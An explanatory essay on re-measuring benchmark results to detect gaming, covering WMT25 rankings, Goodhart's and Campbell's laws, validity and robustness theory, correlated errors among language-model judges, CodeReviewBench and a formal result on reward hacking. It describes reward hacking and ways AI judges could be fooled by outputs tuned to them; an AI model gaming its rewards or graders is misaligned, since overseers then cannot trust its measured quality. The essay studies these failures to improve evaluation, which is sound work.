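# Re-measuring benchmark results: what changed rankings reveal about gaming

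## Benchmarks, graders and the idea of measuring again

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model may lead on a benchmark because it does better work or because it happens to suit the scoring. At WMT25, the 2025 round of a yearly machine translation competition, scoring programs ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did considerably worse than the top systems when people judged the translations, and that it placed between eighth and twelfth from English into Japanese.

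Comparing those two rankings is an example of re-measurement. Re-measurement means scoring the same models again after changing the questions, test conditions, grader or weighting, and checking which models keep their lead.

### What a score stands for

The stakes are high because benchmark results influence the direction of the field. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The article describes a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the deep learning boom.

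A grader is whatever turns an answer into a score. For computer code, it is often a program that runs the code and checks the output. WMT25 used several other kinds. Two large language models rated the translations, as did three smaller models trained to imitate human ratings. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has established that such models are reliable, the organisers instead used a formula that counts the strings of characters a translation shares with a human one. For about half of the language pairs, people marked the errors in each passage and in most cases also scored it from 0 to 100.

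Users care about the target quality, the ability or usefulness that the benchmark is meant to measure. For a translation, that might be whether a reader comes away with the right meaning in natural prose. No grader can measure the target quality directly, so every score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in. This holds for human graders too. When Kocmi and colleagues had several annotators score the same translations, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

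Gaming means raising a score by fitting the measurement instead of improving the target quality, and it doesn't require intent. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it with scoring programs closely related to some of those used in the automatic ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the gap. Training against a good metric is ordinary engineering, but it can still produce score inflation, the part of a score or gain that does not reflect target quality.

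### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that targets spoil measures is older than modern AI. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by way of the money supply. Each country, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of the trouble, but the breakdown looked worst for exactly those measures that the banks had chosen as targets. (Some weakening was to be expected anyway, through regression to the mean: whatever looks steadiest up to the day of choosing tends to look less steady afterwards.)

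At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, the law first appears in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Goodhart meant it as an offhand joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and did not expect anyone to use it seriously. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is much broader than what Goodhart had seen in the monetary data.

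The American psychologist Donald Campbell may have had the idea first. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell's law arguably has precedence. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

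In one of Campbell's examples, from Texarkana, contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more when a pupil's achievement test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell considered such tests valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but poor ones once they aim at the test. Campbell added that people still disagreed about whether tutoring on similar questions from other tests was acceptable. It is similarly unclear whether it is acceptable for developers to train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's.

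It took an outside evaluator to uncover what had happened in Texarkana. Goodhart's account suggests that insiders might not have done so because authorities that set a target often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice manipulation.

Campbell also drew on studies of Soviet industry, which illustrate what happens when the measure changes. A nail factory with a target for total weight made its largest nails, while one with a target for the number of nails would have done best to make its smallest. Ranking two such factories by weight and then by count would reverse their order. A factory that made the sizes builders needed might not come first on either measure, but it should do respectably on both.

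The central claim behind re-measurement is that real quality shows up under any reasonable measurement, while gamed quality shows up only under the one it was fitted to. Campbell shared the common assumption that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that another author had doubted this as early as 1956. For the second measurement to be reasonable, it has to aim at the same quality as the first without making the same mistakes.

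### Splitting a score into parts

Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest kind of proxy as the goal plus random error. For a benchmark score it helps to add one more term:

$$s = q + f + e$$

Here $q$ is the model's target quality and $e$ is noise from luck in which questions came up, randomness in the model's answers, and inconsistency in the grader. The middle term $f$, for fit, covers whatever systematically helps or hurts this model under this measurement but would not under another. It includes memorised answers and a style that the grader overrates. It also includes a real strength that happens to be overrepresented in the questions, so a large $f$ is not by itself proof of gaming.

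Rankings depend on differences between models, so the quantity to follow is the lead of model A over model B:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (f_A - f_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

A grader that is equally harsh on every model shifts $f$ by the same amount for both models, so the shift cancels. Re-measurement keeps the first bracket the same and replaces some or all of the rest. The evaluator observes only how much the sum of the brackets changes, not the individual brackets.

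How much a model's lead changes depends on which part of $f$ the evaluator replaces. Suppose there is no noise and A leads B by 12 points, of which 4 reflect quality, 6 come from familiarity with the questions and 2 come from a style that the grader overrates. Replacing only the questions with ones that favour neither model cuts the lead from 12 to 6. Replacing only the grader with an equally neutral one cuts it from 12 to 10. Replacing both cuts it to the true 4. An evaluator who replaced only the grader would find that five sixths of the lead remained, and might well conclude that nearly all of it was real.

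Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail to track a goal, and each corresponds to a term in the equation. "Regressional" failure comes from $e$, because picking the highest score also selects for good luck. The winner's quality therefore tends to be lower than its score suggests. The other three failures enlarge $f$. In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the far end, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In causal failure, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without improving what they know. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who, in a possibly legendary story, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

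In another of their examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills that would raise scores on two different tests. A second test of the same type could therefore leave that part of $f$ in place. Fit can be specific to a whole family of measurements, in which case switching to another measurement in the family won't expose it.

### What an evaluator can change

The evaluator can write new questions and keep the scoring rule. This replaces the question-specific part of $f$, so memorised answers stop helping, and it also redraws the luck. WMT does this every year. For 2025, the organisers looked for recent texts, such as news articles from February and social media posts from March and April, to limit the overlap with the systems' training data. Changes in test conditions, such as a different time limit, other tools or new wording in the instructions, belong in the same category.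 The grader-specific part of $f$ stays. If a grader overrates long answers, models that write long answers will benefit on the new questions too.

An evaluator can also keep the answers and use a new grader. This removes any advantage a model had with the old grader in particular, but not advantages from lucky guesses or memorised solutions, because the answers are the same. Sometimes the evaluator can predict which models are likely to drop. Before the human scores were out, the WMT25 organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems with re-ranking, which produce several candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. Such a prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, because it could have turned out wrong.

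Changing the grader often means changing other parts of the test too. Human judging is expensive, so the WMT25 annotators worked on only half of the test material, chosen because the systems' translations of it differed most. Any difference between the automatic and human rankings therefore reflects both the change of grader and the change of test material.

The option that takes the least work is to keep every answer and grade and combine them differently. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, and model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 73. If writing counts double, B wins by 74 to 70. This is a rank reversal, in which two models change order when the measurement changes, and here it comes from a different view of what the target quality is, not from gaming. Reweighting can reveal that a lead rests on one narrow component, which may be worth a closer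 look, but it gives no new evidence about whether any single grade was right, and a memorised answer stays in the data with a larger or smaller weight.

### Comparing results from different graders

An evaluator with two sets of scores has to decide what counts as a change. Comparing the scores directly rarely works when the graders are built differently. At WMT25, human evaluators scored most language pairs from 0 to 100, but for two pairs the organisers used a scheme that deducts points for each error according to its type and severity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.8 from English into Japanese and −4.4 from Japanese into Chinese, and both times only the human translation scored higher. Direct comparison is informative when the scale is the same and the questions are equally hard, but equal difficulty is hard to guarantee.

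Comparing gains avoids part of the problem. A gain is the change in score from one version of a model to the next, or from before some training to after it. Subtracting the earlier score removes the grader's general harshness and any fit the model had from the start, which leaves what the training changed. An evaluator can then check whether a gain on the benchmark comes with a gain on an audit test, a second test that nobody has been aiming at. The units still differ, so 5 points may be a large gain on one test and a trivial one on another.

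The usual remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of scores across models. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on a benchmark where the standard deviation is 5. The lead is 10/5 = 2 standard deviations. Under a second grader, A leads by 2 points and the standard deviation is 4, so the lead is 2/4 = 0.5 standard deviations, a quarter of the original. In raw points, it would be one fifth. The drop reflects noise and legitimate differences in what the graders emphasize, along with any gaming, so it is not by itself an estimate of gaming.

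Standardised leads depend on which other models are in the comparison. If a few very weak models join the second test and push its standard deviation from 4 to 8, A's lead there falls from 0.5 to 0.25, though A and B haven't changed. Both measurements should therefore cover the same models. Noise in the second grader also widens the spread and makes every real lead look smaller. To combine scores from their automatic graders, the WMT25 organisers subtracted the median score from each system's score and divided the result by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile. Systems in the bottom quarter then have little influence on the scale, however badly they do.

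Ranks do away with units altogether. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two rankings agree, and a common one, Kendall's tau, works by comparing pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If four models rank A, B, C, D on the first measurement and B, A, C, D on the second, only one of the six pairs, A and B, changes order. The other five keep theirs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

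The drawback of this simplicity is that tau does not reflect the size of the gaps between models. A swap between two models that were practically tied counts as much as one that overturns a huge lead. Tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a swap happens. If C and D had swapped instead of A and B, tau would again be 0.67, although the winner would not have changed. And in a long ranking, one model's fall barely changes tau. Among 20 models there are 190 pairs, so if the leader drops to ninth place and all the others keep their order, 8 pairs reverse and tau is (182 − 8)/190, or about 0.92. Most readers would take that for near-perfect agreement, so an evaluator who suspects one particular model of gaming has to look at that model's own lead as well as at the correlation.

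## Why agreement between independent measurements counts as evidence

When two graders rank models in nearly the same order, the agreement may come from the quality they are meant to measure or from something else the graders share. Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or intelligence.

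### Convergent and discriminant validity

Years before Campbell's law, Donald Campbell worked on this question with another psychologist, Donald Fiske. Their paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), treats every test as a combination of a trait (what the test is for) and a method (how it measures the trait), both of which affect the score. If two similar methods agree about a trait, the measurement is reliable, meaning that a repeat would give much the same result. Agreement between two very different methods is evidence that they measure the trait itself, which is called convergent validity. The difference between reliability and validity is one of degree. Having a language model grade the same answers twice tests reliability, adding a human expert comes closer to testing validity, and adding a second language model falls somewhere in between.

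Convergence alone can mislead, because two methods may both respond to a general impression. Campbell and Fiske recall a 1920 paper in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. They therefore also ask for discriminant validity: a measure should correlate less with measures of other traits. Checking this takes at least two traits and two methods. Here is part of their made-up example, with "correctness" and "clarity" standing in for the traits and two graders for the methods:

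| | Correctness, grader 1 | Clarity, grader 1 | Correctness, grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, grader 1 | 0.51 | | |
| Correctness, grader 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | |
| Clarity, grader 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The two graders' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.57. That is clearly above zero and above the 0.22 correlation between scores that share neither trait nor grader, so the measures pass two of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements. The third is that 0.57 should exceed the correlation between different traits scored by the same grader. Grader 1 passes narrowly, with 0.51. Grader 2 fails, with 0.68, because its correctness scores follow its own clarity scores more closely than they follow grader 1's correctness scores. An evaluator who looked only at the same-trait correlations would have missed this problem. The fourth requirement is that the traits relate to each other in the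 same pattern throughout the table.

Real data often looked much worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. This was partly because the association test was unreliable, but the classmates also seem to have rated how much they liked each other, or something similarly general.

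### Robustness and how it can be an illusion

*Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) reprints a 1981 essay in which the philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea to science as a whole. Wimsatt calls a thing robust if several independent methods detect it. For example, people can see and feel an object's shape but can only see its colour, which may be why seventeenth-century philosophers placed shape in the object and colour in the observer.

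Robustness is appealing because independent methods are unlikely to all mislead at once. If three such methods each have a 10% chance of misleading, all three mislead together only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. By contrast, an argument with ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, is free of error only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.

The calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt gives a case where nobody noticed that independence was missing. In the 1970s most biologists doubted that group selection, meaning natural selection between whole groups of organisms, had much effect in nature. A dozen mathematical models appeared to support them. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group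 selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Different people had built the models, some of them sympathetic to group selection, but the models were not independent because they shared these assumptions.

### The argument in Bayesian form

The 0.1% above is the chance that all the methods mislead. An evaluator wants to know something else, namely how likely a lead is to be real given that the graders confirm it. That also depends on how plausible a real lead was to begin with. Suppose for simplicity that the lead is either entirely real or entirely gamed, and write $C_1$ and $C_2$ for confirmations by two graders. Bayes' theorem gives

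$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid C_1, C_2)}{P(\text{gamed}\mid C_1, C_2)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{gamed})} \times \frac{P(C_1\mid \text{real})}{P(C_1\mid \text{gamed})} \times \frac{P(C_2\mid \text{real}, C_1)}{P(C_2\mid \text{gamed}, C_1)}$$

Suppose a lead is equally likely to be real or gamed, and a grader confirms a real lead with probability 0.9 and a gamed one with probability 0.2. One confirmation multiplies the odds that the lead is real by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which makes it 82% likely to be real.

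If the second grader is just as good and independent, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to 20.25 to 1, a probability of 95%. By "independent" we mean what Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call conditional probabilistic independence: if we already know whether the lead is real, knowing the first grader's verdict doesn't help us predict the second's. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and since each is above 1, every confirmation makes it more likely that the lead is real.

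Now suppose the second grader shares errors with the first. Once the first has confirmed a lead, the second confirms it with probability 0.95 if the lead is real and 0.8 if it is gamed. The second confirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the lead is real by only 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.19, which raises the probability from 82% to 84%. Even if every further grader of this kind multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would take nine of them to match one independent grader.

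The same numbers show what happens if the second grader does not confirm the lead:

| Second grader | Confirms | Does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 36% |
| Shares errors | 84% | 53% |

Agreement from a similar grader should barely change an evaluator's confidence, but disagreement should lower it from 82% to 53%. So a similar grader can still be worth consulting, as long as nobody counts its agreement as independent evidence.

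Agreement from a second grader can even make a lead less likely to be real. Suppose real improvements tend to win under some graders and lose under others, because graders are noisy, while a model tuned to a family of graders wins under nearly all of them. If, after the first confirmation, the second grader confirms a real lead with probability 0.7 and a gamed one with probability 0.8, the probability that the lead is real falls from 82% to 80%. Stegenga and Menon show that this can happen even when the two lines of evidence rest on different materials, assumptions and theories, and each favours the hypothesis on its own.

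In practice the evaluator doesn't know these probabilities, which matters most when measurements conflict. The table gives a definite answer in that case only because it assumes known error rates. In another chapter of the volume by Soler and colleagues, Jacob Stegenga describes a dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinical experience suggested close contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested transmission through the air. Stegenga argues that such conflicts are common in science, that scientists have no principled way to combine evidence of different kinds, and that the advice to look for agreement doesn't help when the evidence conflicts.

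### Ruling out particular explanations

Two graders always have something in common, so an evaluator needs to know which similarities matter. Stegenga and Menon consider a shared assumption harmless if it is practically certain. The dangerous ones might be false and, if false, would bias both measurements in the same direction.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, goes further and gives up on probabilistic independence as the account of what makes evidence diverse. The main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Perhaps the cause was the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, so Brown tried other plants. Perhaps it was some vital force in living matter, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The grains always moved. These experiments were far from independent, since they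 shared the water, the microscope and most of the procedure. What made each one useful was that it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left standing. (Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this account where scientists compare theoretical models instead of experiments.)

Schupbach's point carries over well to benchmarks, because "gamed" covers several different explanations. Suppose the 50% chance of gaming divides equally between memorised answers and a style that the first grader overrates. After the first confirmation, the lead is 82% likely to be real, and each kind of gaming is 9% likely. A second grader, unaffected by style, then marks the same answers. It confirms with probability 0.9 if the lead is real, 0.9 if the model memorised the answers, and 0.1 if the lead was a matter of style. Its confirmation raises the probability of a real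 lead to 89%. More graders of this kind cannot raise it above 90%, however many confirm and however independent their remaining errors, because none of them can distinguish a memorised answer from a genuine one. If the lead also survives a round of new questions marked by the second grader, which a memorised lead would do with probability 0.1, the probability rises from 89% to 99%.

### Are AI graders independent?

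Evaluators often use language models as graders, and they may use models from several companies in the hope that the models' mistakes will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much they differ, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

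Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and on Hugging Face so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Random choice is a rather low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because two good models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But a mistake that two graders share does the same damage to an evaluation whatever caused it.

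Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what a grader does. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated on this task too.

The researchers then used some of the models as judges, replacing the answer key with the judge's own answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated models that were more accurate. In an invented example, the judge gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong. A weak model gets 40 wrong, including all of those 20, and on 12 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge counts those 12 answers as correct, so it gives the model 72 points instead of 60. A strong model gets only 10 wrong, all among the judge's 20, and shares the judge's answer on 6 of them. It gains 6 points for those shared errors but loses 10 on the questions that it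 got right and the judge got wrong, so it receives 86 points instead of 90. The judge still ranks the two models correctly, but it reduces the strong model's lead from 30 points to 14.

Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used 9 language models as judges of 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of problem solving in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers right and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, marked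 against the answer key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore use

$$\kappa_p = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

where chance depends on the two models' accuracies, and agreement takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option. Zero means that two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy would be.

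The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models both resemble a good judge and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Even the remaining correlation may partly reflect real quality, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the free-text answers were. The similarity effect was generally weaker for the larger judges. But Goel and colleagues also found, like Kim and colleagues, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

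All these models are well behind current ones, so the exact numbers may have changed. The studies still show that choosing judges from different companies is not enough to make them independent. Similar doubts apply to translation metrics that share a bias and to ensembles of reward models, which score answers during training.

### CodeReviewBench and the agreement of its judges

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a current benchmark, relies on this kind of agreement. It ranks AI tools that review proposed changes to software, using reviews from public GitHub projects to check whether developers fixed what the tools pointed out. The judge, a small language model called GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the developer's later fixes, then identifies which suggestions match a fix. A company could try to game this by writing suggestions that the judge easily matches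 to whatever the developer does next. Zhang and colleagues reply that agreement between judges, together with similar results from a second scoring method, suggests that the judge "is not easily fooled by surface-level optimization".

GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each decided which suggestions matched which fixes for 180 proposed changes, and their decisions agreed at a kappa of 0.86. That is high, because kappa, like the similarity measure above, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. All three models worked from the same lists, so the figure covers only the matching step. When each model also made its own lists, the scores that different pairs of models gave to individual changes had correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. The second scoring method, which skips the lists and compares each comment directly with the later code, agreed with the main one at a kappa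 of 0.63.

So the 0.86 is good evidence that matches do not depend much on which of the three models does the matching, but it does not show that the judge is hard to fool. The Bayesian calculation depends mainly on how often a second judge confirms a gamed lead that the first has already confirmed. The 0.86 does not measure this, because the 180 changes were a sample of ordinary reviews and nobody had written suggestions designed to trick the judge. If all three models could be fooled by the same trick, kappa on ordinary reviews could still be 0.86. A direct test would be to write suggestions that look like matches but did not prompt the fix, and see whether any of the judges rejects them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may share blind spots with the tools it grades, and that agreement between judges would not reveal them.

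Human experts provided a better check by repeating the matching on 125 suggestions without seeing the judge's decisions. Excluding 14 cases in which they were uncertain, they agreed with the judge 86% of the time, a kappa of 0.71. GPT-5 Nano's kappas with the other two models were higher, at 0.90 and 0.84. This fits the pattern Campbell and Fiske described, in which similar methods agree with each other more than with a different one. It only hints at shared error, because the samples differed and the experts also make mistakes.

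In a second task, experts assessed 150 comments without seeing either the judge's output or the developer's response. The tools whose comments they more often found accurate also tended to score higher on the benchmark's precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that match a fix. The rank correlation across 11 tools was 0.69. This is more persuasive than the agreement between judges, because a comment written to please the judge would have no obvious advantage with these experts. With as few as six comments for some tools, it supports only a rough ordering. (Most of the authors work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it evaluates.)

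Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking with one from a fixed set of 50 proposed changes, for which experts had listed the issues a reviewer should find. This second ranking relies on expert opinion instead of developers' behaviour, although a language model still does the matching. The two precision rankings again correlated at 0.69, with a wide 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.94. But the correlation was −0.05 for F1, the benchmark's default score, which combines precision with recall (the share of issues that a tool catches).

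The F1 rankings could differ this much without any tool having gamed either of them. F1 is an average of precision and recall that leans towards the lower of the two. Developers fix issues selectively, and in the GitHub data recall is usually lower, so tools that comment a lot do well. On the expert set precision is usually lower, so tools that comment sparingly do well. Many tools are good at one and poor at the other. For example, on the GitHub data CodeRabbit came first of 15 in recall and fourteenth in precision, while Graphite came second in precision and fourteenth in recall.

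## How rankings change without gaming and hold despite it

CodeReviewBench's two F1 rankings were almost unrelated, which could happen without any tool gaming the benchmark. Such disagreements are normal, because if two metrics differ at all, some pair of possible models will change places between them.

### Why different metrics must disagree somewhere

The proof comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding what it does. The reward is often only a rough version of what they want, and reward hacking happens when training on it leads to poor results judged by what they actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible.

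They describe a system by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function gives every policy $\pi$ a value $J(\pi)$, the total reward that the policy earns on average. Two reward functions are "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

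Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one value and lowers the other. If we replace policies with models and reward functions with metrics, this is a rank reversal.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. The owner might use a simpler proxy that counts only some of the rooms:

| Rooms the robot cleans | True value | Proxy counting the attic | Proxy counting the attic and bedroom |
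|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the correct order. The proxy that counts two rooms scores these policies equally, which doesn't count as a reversal. It doesn't reverse the order of any other combinations of rooms either, so it is unhackable. Ignoring the kitchen is safe because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms that the proxy counts.

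The safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 90% of days. Its true value and its value under the two-room proxy are both 0.9. Another robot cleans only the kitchen, every day, for a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, so the proxy ranks the worse robot first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two nontrivial reward functions avoid all reversals only if they rank the policies in exactly the same order. (A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value.) The set of all policies that may choose actions at random contains an open set. So does the set of all policies whose value is within a small distance of the best possible,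 so considering only strong policies doesn't rule out reversals.

The reason is roughly that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two weighted sums order the policies differently, some small adjustment to those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other, and an open set allows small adjustments in every direction. The argument also applies to benchmarks that average the grades of individual answers, because a model's expected score is then a weighted sum of the probabilities of its possible answers.

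A leaderboard, however, contains a finite number of models. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one non-trivial counterpart that orders the policies differently without reversing any pair. To find one, they gradually change the reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives the counterpart. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, where metrics that don't tie the policies must either agree on their order or reverse it.

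The finite theorem establishes that a partner exists, but an evaluator's second metric may not be one. Metrics that differ will rank some pairs of possible models differently, and whether a leaderboard includes such a pair depends on which models people happened to build. A reversal alone therefore shows that the metrics differ, but not that anyone gamed either of them. Because the definition treats both metrics alike, a reversal also doesn't show which one is at fault. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable pair of metrics is far from a guarantee of hacking.

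Their definition also counts reversals of any size, though they suggest ignoring small ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a rule for doing this in a related problem, where a system plans using an inaccurate simulation of its environment. There, a reversal counts only if both sides of the disagreement exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$. An evaluator could apply the same rule to benchmarks. With a threshold of 1 point, a lead of 0.3 points that turns into a deficit of 0.4 would not count.

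### How much a lead should shrink by chance

The theorem concerns expected values, but observed scores include luck, so a high scorer will tend to score closer to the average on a new test. Evaluators can calculate the size of this effect, called regression to the mean.

Suppose that the quality of the models on a leaderboard has a standard deviation of 4 points, that noise has a standard deviation of 3, and that no model has any particular fit to the benchmark. The share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is the benchmark's reliability:

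$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2} = 0.64$$

If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, a model that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality of 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 points above average. That is also its expected score on an equivalent new test.

Now suppose the model scores only 2 points above average on the new test, after scoring 10 above on the first. Its expected score was 6.4, but its quality is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.64) = 2.4, and the new test adds noise of 3, for a combined standard deviation of √(2.4² + 3²) = 3.84. The result is (6.4 − 2)/3.84, or about 1.15 standard deviations below expectation, and about one in eight honest models with the same first score would do at least as badly. An evaluator who expected the full 10 points again would compare the drop of 8 with the noise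 of two tests, √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, and conclude that a drop this large had only a 3% chance of happening, which many people would find suspicious.

Chance also reverses rankings. If a rival scored 7 points above average on the first test, its expected score on the second is about 4.5 points above average, 1.9 behind the leader's. But the difference between the two new scores has a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the rival will overtake the leader 36% of the time, assuming that the two models' luck is independent.

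To estimate reliability, an evaluator can split the questions into random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. In this example the correlation would be only 0.47, because a half-length test has twice the noise variance. A standard correction for length brings it back to 0.64. But both halves have the same grader, and if some questions have leaked, both halves will probably contain some of them. The method therefore counts a model's fit to the benchmark as quality.

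Fit also shrinks when the evaluator replaces whatever the models were fitted to. If fit varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, only 16/(16 + 4 + 9) = 55% of the variance reflects quality, and the expected score on the new test falls from 6.4 to 5.5. The extra shrinkage does not prove gaming either, because fit includes real strengths as well as memorised answers.

### Picking the best of many

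The discussion so far applies to any model with a high score. But developers often test several models to choose which one to publish, as some have done with private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

Suppose a developer trains 27 equally good variants, tests each one, and publishes only the best score. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard error of each score (its typical random error) is 3 points, the winner looks about 6 points better than it is. On a new test, it will lose those 6 points on average. The average inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.6 standard errors for 2 variants to 1.5 for 10 and 2.5 for 100.

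This is a form of gaming, since the published score rises but the model's quality does not. But if 27 developers each submitted one equally good model, the top score would be just as inflated without anyone doing anything questionable, and the winner's score would drop just as much on a new test. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know how many variants each developer tried.

Choosing the highest-scoring variant does favor quality when the variants differ in quality. If the quality of the 27 variants has a standard deviation of 4 points, their scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the top score is about 10 points above average. The expected quality of that variant is 6.4 points above average, as before. The developer was right to choose it, although its score is too high by about 3.6 points.

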